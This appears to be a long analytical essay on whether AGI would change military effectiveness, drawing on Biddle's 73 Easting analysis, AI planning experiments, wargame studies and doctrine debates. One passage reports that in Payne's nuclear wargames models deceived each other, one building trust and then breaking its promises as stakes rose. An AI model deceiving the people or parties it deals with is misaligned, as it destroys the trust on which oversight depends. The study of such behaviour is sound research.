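The Gulf War allows a rough test of how much such a staff might achieve. Suppose the Republican Guard brigade at 73 Easting had the same soldiers and weapons, and no robots, but also had software that read every report, tracked every unit and drafted orders. Biddle did not carry out this exercise, so the sorting in the table is an inference from his account.

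| Iraqi error | Work for an AI staff | Work for trained people | Could the AI staff have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outposts gave no warning | Notice a missed check-in and alert every crew | Keep the radios working; man the tanks quickly | Largely |
| Artillery was uncoordinated | Predict where the Americans will be and time the guns together | Report sightings; aim and load the guns | Partly |
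| Tanks stood on the surface behind loose sand | Recognise that the sand gives them away; plan better positions | Dig dozens of deep pits and practise fighting from them | Only the plan |

Warning is the easiest of the three because the outposts' silence was already enough to go on.

The artillery problem is harder, as some hypothetical timings show. A vehicle moving at 30 km an hour covers 500 metres in a minute. If a sighting takes one minute to reach the guns, the crews need another minute to aim, and the shells fly for 40 seconds, the vehicle will have moved more than 1.3 km by the time the shells land. Software could cut the first minute to a few seconds, but the vehicle would still move more than 800 metres. The software would therefore also have to predict the vehicle's route, and somebody would have to see the vehicle first.

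The Guard's tank positions were poor partly from lack of knowledge. It had the time and labour to pile sand around its tanks, so it could presumably have put that effort to better use. An AI staff with one aerial photograph might have told the commander that the berms gave away his tanks' positions, because nothing else stood out in the desert. But good positions also needed engineers with digging machines, officers who checked the work, and crews who had practised driving up a ramp to fire.

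In Biddle's simulation, correcting the warning alone barely changed American losses, so an AI staff that could correct only the warning would have achieved almost nothing. If the defenders had already dug good positions, the same correction would have raised American losses from five vehicles to almost 50. This evidence suggests that an AI staff is most useful to an army whose soldiers already do the physical work well but whose headquarters are poor.

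Its value also depends on the enemy's equipment. When the simulated Americans had no thermal sights, correcting only the warning raised their losses from 16 to 39. These figures probably overstate the AI's value, because the simulated Iraqi crews fought to American standards. The simulation didn't test better artillery, so an AI staff's contribution to artillery is unknown.

The example counts against the premise that AGI is merely equipment, since two of the three errors were largely or partly staff failures. However, an AI that can think but not dig would give an unskilled army only part of the modern system, and adopting only part may give little protection. Robots that could dig would remove much of this limit, but building them would require advances in machinery as well as in AI.

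### Which army has the AI

The effect of an AI staff depends on which armies have one. In another example with invented figures, a weapon kills 30% of exposed soldiers in an hour, and the stronger army leaves 20% of its soldiers exposed while the weaker army leaves 60%. Neither army can reduce its exposure below 10%, and an AI staff removes half of the exposure above that minimum. This lowers the stronger army's exposure to 15% and the weaker army's to 35%.

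| Who has an AI staff | Stronger army's losses per hour | Weaker army's losses per hour | Weaker army's loss rate compared with the stronger army's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 18% | 3.0 times |
| Only the stronger army | 4.5% | 18% | 4.0 times |
| Both | 4.5% | 10.5% | 2.3 times |
| Only the weaker army | 6% | 10.5% | 1.8 times |

If only the stronger army has the AI, its lead grows, but not enormously, because a skilled army has few errors left to correct. It might gain more from doing something new, such as attacking faster than people can plan, but this calculation leaves out that kind of gain.

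If both armies have AGI, the weaker one catches up. Biddle expects slow advances and rare breakthroughs when both sides are careful, so the spread of AGI could produce more stalemates. That would matter greatly to a country that relies on having better officers than its enemies, even if the average battle changed little.

Relative losses change most when only the weaker army has the AI. This could happen because some developers publish the weights of their models, and a threatened state might adopt such a model sooner than a confident state would.

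This assumes that both armies can follow the AI's advice equally well. If the weaker army could remove only a fifth of its excess exposure, it would lose 15% an hour. With AI on both sides, its loss rate would then be 3.3 times the stronger army's, a higher ratio than if neither had AI. AGI would then widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, as Biddle says other technologies do. Its effect on that gap therefore depends a good deal on whether an AI staff replaces training or requires it.

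Politics could affect this too. Rulers who fear coups avoid delegating to junior officers, which keeps their armies from using the modern system. *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that a dictator with obedient robot forces would no longer need to fear a coup. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner presents this as a danger to freedom, but losing that fear would also remove an obstacle to fighting well, though the ruler would still have to trust whoever controlled the software.

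### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

One can also accept that AI will enter headquarters but deny that it can take over the most important work there. The best-known version of this argument is in *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022). Avi Goldfarb, an economist who studies AI, and Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who studied military computer systems, argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes human judgement more valuable.

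Prediction means inferring missing information from data, for example whether a blur in a photograph is a tank. Judgement, in the narrow sense used here, means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Every decision needs both, along with data and an action. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Likewise, an army that can make thousands of predictions a day needs people to decide what to do about them.

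The silent outposts at 73 Easting show how the two fit together. A commander should sound the alarm when:

chance of an attack > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the commander should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 2%. Prediction can estimate that chance, but deciding how much worse a missed attack would be takes judgement. After six weeks of bombing, radios may fail every night, and a 2% rule could send exhausted crews running to their tanks each time until they stopped responding. The commander might then decide that false alarms do more harm than he had thought.

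*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), an earlier version of the argument, explains when a machine can act alone. If people can state their judgement in advance, as with the alarm rule, one decision at the top can cover thousands of cases. In medicine, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to weigh each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work the same way.

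| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong targets |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

They think that in war the data are mostly poor and the judgements difficult. They also expect AI to create more work for people, as earlier technologies did. Engines automated movement and firepower, and digital networks later automated much of the collection of information, but each change created new tasks elsewhere, and headquarters grew. With AI, even a corporal may have to understand local politics, check whether the data behind a prediction are sound, and reprogram a system when something unexpected happens.

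The enemy will make this harder, because it can invent tactics that are missing from the training data, corrupt the data, or spread disinformation to divide the people who set the goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that an adversary facing a machine that is good at solving a problem will try to change the problem. In the abstract of their 2022 article, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they predict uncertainty and "organizational friction" instead of quick robotic wars and decisive shifts in power.

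This is a strong argument against replacing commanders with present machines, but a weaker argument for discounting AGI than it seems. Most of what Biddle means by force employment isn't judgement in the narrow sense. An Iraqi commander could have known exactly which outcomes he wanted and still left his tanks on the surface. If people set the goals and machines did the rest, the machines would still supply much of the skill that Biddle says decides battles.

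The sceptic's case is stronger if judgement is used broadly, to mean all skilled decision-making in command. A War on the Rocks article on campaign planning argues that the most important choices arise where nobody knows what will cause what, and that more analysis can't remove this uncertainty. It warns that a tidy AI-written plan can hide choices that nobody has made. It therefore recommends that AI offer commanders several consistent ways of framing a campaign, and that planners find where each one fails. An AGI would face the same uncertainty, but that alone doesn't mean it would make worse decisions than people.

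### Systems that choose among goals

In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay attributed the progress in AI to machine learning and said that it was not progress towards AGI. Their argument may therefore be wrong about a system that sets its own goals, even if it is right about the systems they had in mind.

If a commander tells an AGI to hold a river for ten days and lose as few soldiers as possible, the AGI has to decide whether to give up a town, whether to use the reserve on the third day, and how many shells a bridge is worth. Each decision requires putting a value on an outcome, which is judgement even in the narrow sense. The commander has made one such judgement, and the machine may make hundreds. A system could also study a commander's past choices and predict how he would rank two plans, which would make judgement another thing to predict. Better machine prediction makes human judgement more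 valuable only while machines cannot supply the judgement as well.

Goldfarb and Lindsay have two good replies. The first is that major wars are rare and differ from one another, so a machine has few examples from which to learn what a commander would want in a new one. That is a reason to expect mistakes, though human commanders have few examples too. The second is that somebody with legitimate authority has to choose the aims of a war and answer for them. That is convincing about who ought to decide, but a government could keep full control of its war aims while its machines determined how well its army fought.

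In practice, it may be hard to separate the machine's part in a decision from the commander's. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI systems on US defence networks increasingly determine which data count and which options reach a commander. A person may then make the final choice from a list that software has shortened. They call this a "reconfiguration of agency", and their view contradicts the premise that AI is one more piece of equipment. Their essay contains reasoning but no measurements, so it can't show how often the software changes a decision.

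*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College study, also finds that AI redistributes thinking within a headquarters as well as speeding it up. Pfaff expects commanders and staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and weighing what they don't know. That leaves people with the work Goldfarb and Lindsay expect them to keep, at least while people interpret information better than machines do.

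### Anthony King's scepticism

In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), the British military sociologist Anthony King argues that armed forces use AI mainly to process data for intelligence, planning, targeting and cyber operations, while officers still command. He denies that AI will automate war. He sees the larger change as a close partnership between armed forces and technology companies, whose engineers help soldiers adapt the software to their needs.

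Goldfarb and Lindsay, drawing on King's earlier work, divide command into defining the mission, managing operations and motivating people. They think AI can help with management but can't replace leadership. The 2008 war in Georgia suggests why motivation matters. If Eisler is right that Georgian morale collapsed, an AI staff could have placed every platoon well and still not have kept the soldiers in position.

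King's evidence helps correct predictions that ignore how armies use AI. But it comes from systems that fall short of AGI, and people remain in charge partly because companies design their products to suit present headquarters. The evidence also fits poorly with the argument for discounting AGI, because King finds armies using AI for planning and intelligence, which are closer to force employment than to weaponry. His case depends more on the claim that command is a collective human activity, in which members of a staff have to understand and trust one another. An AGI might produce an excellent plan and still fail to get a division to carry it out.

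### Claims of decisive advantage

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be decisive, and he uses the Gulf War to show how. By his figures, the Coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the Coalition's.

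The analogy requires a lead worth 20 to 30 years of progress at the earlier pace. If a century of progress took ten years, a lead of two or three years would be enough. A one-year lead would be enough only if research ran 20 to 30 times as fast as before. That speed depends on testing and production as well as thinking, because engineers have to build a new aircraft before they can test whether it flies.

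Aschenbrenner's account of the 1991 Gulf War is also doubtful. He writes that the Coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey later estimated that the Coalition heavily outnumbered them. He also credits the result to technology alone. The Pentagon's report to Congress, which War on the Rocks quotes, similarly described a "military-technological revolution" in the war. If Biddle is right that the result also depended on Iraqi mistakes, the analogy can't show what a technological lead would do against a skilled opponent.

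Aschenbrenner could use Biddle's explanation to rebuild his case. A state with AGI might have both new weapons and a better staff, while its rival had neither. The rival's officers would be as competent as before, but their methods might not work against the new weapons. Competent armies were exposed in 1914 because nobody had yet learned how to move under the new firepower, which makes 1914 a better analogy here than 1991. If AGI produced new threats faster than rivals could develop methods to meet them, even capable opponents would not adapt in time.

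Aschenbrenner also expects automated factories to build "billions of drones". Biddle's theory gives this argument from preponderance less weight unless the drones survive long enough to be useful, though the war in Ukraine suggests that cheap drones can matter even when most fail. Aschenbrenner's claim that better sensors could find even the quietest missile submarines is weaker, because signals travel poorly through seawater. Lawfare notes that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, which gives him a financial interest in it but doesn't make it wrong.

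Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a similar view of the stakes in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), comparing the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. This comparison has some of the same problems as the Gulf War one, because Hernán Cortés had not only better weapons but also many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population during the war.

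"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyber attack or even by bombing its data centres, if they fear that it will give the rival lasting dominance. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and recommends it as a form of deterrence. This main argument doesn't require the advantage to be real. Sceptics about AGI should therefore take it seriously too, because a government that wrongly believes in decisive advantage could still start a war over it.

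Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are more cautious. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee that draws on their paper of the same name, Mitre (2025) lists "wonder weapons" as the first problem. His example is a cyber attack so effective that the victim can't retaliate in kind. He asks what the US government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% in the field. He calls the emergence of AGI plausible and its pace uncertain.

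The next problem Mitre discusses is a systemic shift in military power, and here his reasoning is much closer to Biddle's. He cites Michael Horowitz's research on military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well usually matters more than inventing it. This can be true even if wonder weapons are possible. A weapon that works once, before anyone can respond, benefits whoever has it first. But a military has to reorganise to benefit from a new way of planning and coordinating, and rivals may do that better than the inventor.

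*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related argument about whole countries. It distinguishes the sprint to build the most advanced AI from the marathon of collecting its benefits while limiting accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that loses the sprint could still come out ahead. However, if the winner could use a short lead to disarm its rivals, the longer competition might never take place.

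### RAND's four competitions

In a January 2026 report, Burdette and colleagues examine which parts of warfare AI would change rather than whether it will be decisive. They divide war into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They expect AI to favour hiding, by aiding deception, and eventually cyber defence, by improving software. The competitions over quantity and command are more relevant to whether AI is equipment.

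They argue that AI will make large forces cheaper. Their example, as reported by ScienceBlog, sets 300 very capable aircraft, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 simpler ones. Under Lanchester's equations, the larger force wins because 950² is greater than 9 × 300². A robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than a piloted Chinese J-20, so three of them would cost about 64% as much as one J-20. The equations have little empirical support, so these figures show only that a larger force of simpler aircraft could plausibly beat a more capable one at a lower price.

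Training may matter more here than the price of the aircraft. Uncrewed aircraft need no pilots, so an air force could store them for years, like missiles, and test them occasionally. Software would supply skill that air forces now build slowly by training individual pilots. This is the RAND report's clearest example of AI providing part of the skill with which a force uses its equipment.

Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units choose how to achieve them, rather than rely on a single machine general or on swarms that act entirely alone. More intelligence at headquarters doesn't change this, because forward units and headquarters each know things that the other doesn't. At 73 Easting, McMaster could see the Iraqi tanks through a sandstorm, and an AI at corps headquarters would have needed his report before it could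 plan anything. The argument is weaker where networks carry everything that forward units see, and stronger under heavy jamming.

They recommend mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience to the US military. They also expect an armed force that adds AI to its existing methods to do worse than one that rethinks those methods, so an army with the best model could lose to one that had reorganised around an ordinary model. An AGI might also be able to design the reorganisation, since that is cognitive work, but generals and ministers would still have to be willing to carry it out.

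## How well AI systems now plan and command

The case for rebuilding a headquarters around AI depends on whether AI can do useful staff work. Armed forces have begun to test this, mostly on the narrow task of writing courses of action. These are a staff's proposed plans for carrying out a mission, which a commander compares before choosing one.

### Writing plans for the US Air Force

In September 2025 the US Air Force held the third of its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and one Air Force team brought planning software, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Their tasks included planning an air strike and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to the official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable.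 The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable.

This compares the best tool with typical people. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, allowed an hour for them, and kept everyone under pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software started with the same 20 or so pages of documents, including statistics on missiles and jammers, but the people forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had tidied all the data beforehand so that its software could read them.

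The result therefore partly reflects memory. Better memory would help real staffs, which are also tired and overloaded, but an experienced staff working on familiar problems with its own systems would probably have done better than 48%. The simulation also handled weather poorly, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Assessors rated a plan "viable" if they thought it would work, without testing it against an enemy.

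Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and nobody corrected mistakes between steps, about 67% of plans would be free of errors. The same calculation for people, at 48%, gives almost zero, but human staffs do better than that because they catch each other's mistakes.

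The previous experiment, DASH-2, suggests that AI mistakes may be hard to catch. The task was to match a set of targets with a set of aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. But he also said, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force press release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* was more favorable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It added that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90% in one case. The companies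 had only two weeks to write their software, so these error rates are weak evidence of what a longer project could achieve.

Suppose 70% of plans are sound and a planner needs two minutes to check each one. On average he finds a sound plan in about three minutes, which is much faster than writing one. But if he misses the flaw in half of the bad plans, more than one in six of the plans he accepts will be flawed. The gain in speed is safe only if the people checking know the subject well, and they may lose that knowledge if software does most of the planning.

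One experiment in 2026 tried to combine tools from earlier DASH events (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). In another, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

The best-known forerunner of these tools is COA-GPT, which US Army researchers published in 2024. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes how a commander enters a mission as text or images and receives courses of action within seconds. Its developers tested COA-GPT in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. DASH used problems closer to real operations and gave human planners the same problems.

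Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) to warn against trusting numerical scores for plans. He retells an apocryphal story in which Pentagon officials fed every available figure about Vietnam into a computer in 1967 and asked when they would win. The computer's output was that they had won in 1965. The enemy's reactions, morale and chance are hard to score, so a plan can rate highly and still fail. The same caution applies to the DASH figures, for human plans as much as for machine ones.

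### Working out what the problem is

Before a staff proposes anything, it has to read the situation and state the problem, a step called mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty AI models on this step using ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. Planning experts listed 1,257 points that a good brief should make or mistakes it should avoid. Another model then graded the briefs, and it agreed with four human planners about as well as they agreed with each other.

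The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the points right. The table gives the share of desirable points that the main group of sixteen models made.

| Kind of point | Share made |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Needs several facts combined | 49% |
| Has to be inferred | 33% |
| Limits on what the force may do | 72% |
| Decisions the commander will face, and where to watch for them | 38% |
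| Information the commander still needs | 31% |

In one scenario, American forces have to protect civilians in Cuba, and the commander's whole approach is to weaken the government's hold by doing so. Claude Opus 5 listed the government's weaknesses in one part of its brief and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but it never explained how protecting civilians would have that effect. Omissions like this made up about 60% of the failures. The models also made roughly four of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving them more time to reason did not reliably help.

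The low scores on future decisions matter for Biddle's theory, because a commander has to anticipate the choice of when to commit reserves. But no human staff wrote briefs for comparison, since one brief takes a planning team a week or more, so nobody knows whether people would score 90% or 50%. The planners in the study agreed only moderately about what counted as a pass, and a 3,000-word limit led some models to leave out points they made when allowed to write more.

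Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military. In an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company claims to shorten planning by 36%. It might benefit from showing that ordinary models fall short on their own, but it has published the briefs and the grades, so others can check them.

Claude Fable 5.1 failed for a different reason. Its safety filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief it wrote for one of the ten crises. A headquarters could probably get a military version without that filter, but the incident shows that a model's average score can hide a complete failure in a particular crisis.

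The US Naval War College met similar problems on a larger scale in Global 21, a wargame with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Its analysts gave game data to several AI tools. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by the organisers Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, reports that such tools can struggle to see which player's decisions matter and to separate important developments from the noise of a complex battle. The paper calls the tools "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, but they are ordinary language models. The officer who ignored the silence of his outposts at 73 Easting faced a much simpler version of the same difficulty.

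### Language models in wargames

Wargames add the opponent that planning tests leave out. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose at the same time each turn. Each announced an intention and separately picked an action, so a model could act against its stated intention.

The models did deceive each other. Infostart's *Atomháborút is kirobbantana a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study, describes how Claude built trust by keeping its word while tension was low, then broke its promises once the stakes rose. Deceiving an enemy is a large part of generalship, so this is a real capability. But the models' results were erratic and varied with whether a game had a deadline. Claude won all of its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those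 with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline.

These games drew attention mainly because the players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them (Panda and Reddie 2026, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*). Panda and Reddie suspect that the models learned this from strategic writing, which is full of threats and has few examples of restraint. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a smaller experiment that suggests the rules of the game were the cause instead. Its AI players found peaceful ways out of a border crisis in two versions of the game and turned to nuclear weapons only in a third, which told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, too few to show which explanation is right, but the results suggest that the wording of an order can matter as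 much as the choice of model.

Fewer studies compare models with people. Payne summarises a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now old, but failing to distinguish between opponents would be a serious weakness in a commander, who has to judge the particular enemy he faces.

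Very few of these studies involve taking ground. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models fought each other in a strategy game in which each side saw only part of the map. Of 54 matches, 46 ended in a nuclear victory and only four in conquest by ground forces. The conquests were quicker, averaging about 12 turns against 19, so most models neglected a method that worked. About 6% of their actions broke the rules of the game. The developers changed the rules several times during the study, and no people played, so the study can't show how well the models played by human standards.

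*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) describes a test closer to small-unit fighting, in which a language model set the plan for a team in a combat video game and separately trained software carried it out. Human teams still won most games against this combination, but it won 25.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a conventional scripted opponent and 1.1% for the trained software without the language model. The test had only 15 participants, and players could recover by picking up health packs, which makes exposure to fire far less dangerous than it is for infantry.

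Marine Corps University has just begun a better test, a tournament running from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 in which military players face an AI that adapts to its opponent. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* describes two scenarios, a battle between carrier groups and a drone swarm, neither of which is a land battle. Participants must finish at least five games of each, so the results should show whether people learn to exploit patterns in the AI's play.

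Even a convincing win would show only that a plan works in a simulation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that when a language model both plays a side and judges the results, it determines both what an actor attempts and what happens next. A bad plan can then succeed because the model judges it using the same mistaken assumptions that produced it. The Marine Corps game avoids this by using a separate combat simulator, though the simulator's model of combat could be wrong in other ways.

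### Aircraft that software flies

AI has done better at flying fighters. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in a simulator. The two sides fought only with guns, and the software always had its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft does not have.

DARPA and the Air Force then put similar software into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots on board did not have to take over, but officials did not disclose who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the defence company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in practice long-range combat, including against another real Gripen. Saab reported that the software carried out the manoeuvres and told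 the pilot when to fire. These flights show that the software's skill carries over from simulators to real aircraft, but not how often it would beat a good pilot whose aircraft was jamming its radar.

Air combat suits machine learning because the physics is well understood, few objects are involved, and software can practise millions of times in simulation. AI's performance there still counts against the claim that it is only equipment, because software now supplies at least some of a fighter pilot's skill. On the ground, a tank platoon crossing broken country must deal with mud, wire, civilians and hidden infantry, which simulators represent much less accurately than air combat.

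### Guidance and targeting in current wars

In Ukraine, the most common use of AI in combat is to steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight, after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. The pilot picks the target, and the software tracks it. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10-20% to about 70-80%. These are broad estimates and did not come from a controlled trial. If they are roughly right, this cheap addition raises the number of hits per 100 drones from about 15 to about 75.

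However, this AI is used in weapons rather than in headquarters, and the drone war so far suggests that careful troops can only partly adapt to it.

The campaigns of 2026 have produced claims about AI that are harder to assess. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026). His claim is about protecting aircraft rather than finding targets, and it is difficult to count losses that did not happen. Infostart repeats reports that American forces used Claude in the Venezuela operation of January 2026. If the reports are true, officers found the model useful enough to use, but the reports don't establish what it did or how well it worked.

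To judge AI-assisted targeting, an outsider would need to know how many targets the software found, how many it got wrong, and how analysts would have done in the same time without it. Bloomberg published one such comparison in 2024. Soldiers in an American corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer software is probably more accurate. Even the older version could be useful if people checked what it found, because it could search far more images than the soldiers could. But checking takes time, and commanders who want to strike hundreds of targets a day will be tempted to skip it.

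### Long tasks and enemies who adapt

Commanding a battle takes days, but most of the tests so far last an hour or less. The best-known measure of longer work comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

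METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so its results don't show how far the newest models have gone. A 50% success rate is also much too low for many military purposes.

The larger difficulty is that the tasks are mostly software, which gives unusually clear feedback. A programmer who changes a line can run the program and see whether it works, but a staff that moves a brigade may not learn for two days whether that was wise, and can't go back and try the alternative. In 2025 METR scored some of its tasks for "messiness", which covers features such as changing surroundings, scarce information and opponents who exploit poor play. The tasks averaged about 3 out of a possible 16, and none scored above 8. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but were improving at a similar rate on the more and less messy ones. The trend may well carry over to military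 work from a lower starting point, although none of METR's tasks was as messy as a battle.

An enemy adds something that bugs in a program don't have, because he studies what you do and changes his behaviour. Suppose an attacker can use a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough reserves to block one. The attacker's chances of success might be:

| | Defender blocks north | Defender blocks south |
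|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 20% | 80% |
| Attack in the south | 60% | 20% |

The north is the better road if both are open. Software that always recommends it will succeed 20% of the time once the defender has noticed the pattern. The attacker does best by choosing at random and taking the north only 40% of the time, which gives a 44% chance of success whatever the defender does:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%

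Computers are very good at this sort of calculation when the numbers are known, which is why they play poker so well, and the Marine Corps' AI opponent uses such methods. But in war the staff has to guess the percentages from reports that the enemy may have faked, and the enemy may have an option the staff doesn't know about, such as a newly built third road.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, admits that the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war in its games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports his hope that AI versions of particular commanders might help, and his warning that adversaries "may think differently than we do". That difference is as much a problem for training as for testing, because an AI that practises against copies of itself, or against Americans' idea of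 a Chinese general, may become excellent at beating opponents who don't behave like real ones.

Human officers have the same problem, and peacetime armies have often prepared for the wrong opponent. In Payne's games, models also reasoned about what a rival believed. But AI's success in cyber tests does not settle the matter, because nobody was defending those networks. The evidence still lacks a trial in which an AI staff and a human staff command equal forces over several days against a skilled opponent who is trying to fool them.

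### Evidence on each part of the modern system

Biddle's theory divides force employment into parts that can be assessed separately. For most of these parts, the closest evidence is about a related task. The searches done for the table found no direct test of an AI directing soldiers on real ground.

| Element | What an AI would have to do | Best evidence of performance | What the evidence leaves out |
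|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Choose positions and routes that the enemy can't see | None found. On the opposite task, finding targets, Maven identified tanks about 60% of the time in 2024, against 84% for soldiers | Hiding one's own troops; newer software |
| Suppression | Time fire so that it covers troops while they move | None found. DASH tools planned support for air strikes, which can include suppressing air defences | Infantry under fire, and fire that has to shift as they advance |
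| Combined arms | Coordinate different forces so that each covers the others' weaknesses | In DASH-3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's, according to DVIDS | Land forces; carrying out the plan; an enemy who reacts |
| Small-unit manoeuvre | Lead a few soldiers from cover to cover and exploit openings | A 25.6% win rate against human teams in a video game, in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* | Real terrain, fear, injury and the physical work |
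| Reserves | Hold troops back and commit them at the right time and place | None found. In the tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, models made 38% of the points about coming decisions | Making the decision itself; a human score for comparison |

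## What slows the military adoption of machine judgement

An AI that could do all of a staff's work would change nothing until an army connected it to its own data, retrained its officers and let it influence real orders. Sceptics argue that armies make such changes too slowly for AGI to matter soon, even if software becomes capable of judgement, broadly defined as all skilled decision-making in command. But armies have changed at very different speeds. In Ukraine, drones overtook artillery as the main cause of casualties in about two years.

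### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, studied why some new ways of fighting spread quickly and others hardly spread at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt an innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this ability to change "organisational capital" and the whole argument "adoption-capacity theory".

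The table applies both costs to three of his cases, as Albert Chavez's review of the book describes them. The row on AI is an inference from the theory.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high at first, then falling | Low | A few states got them, which widened the gap between major powers and the rest |
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers instead |
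| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |
| An AI staff | Low to use a model, very high to develop a leading one | High | Access would probably spread widely, and skilled use much less |

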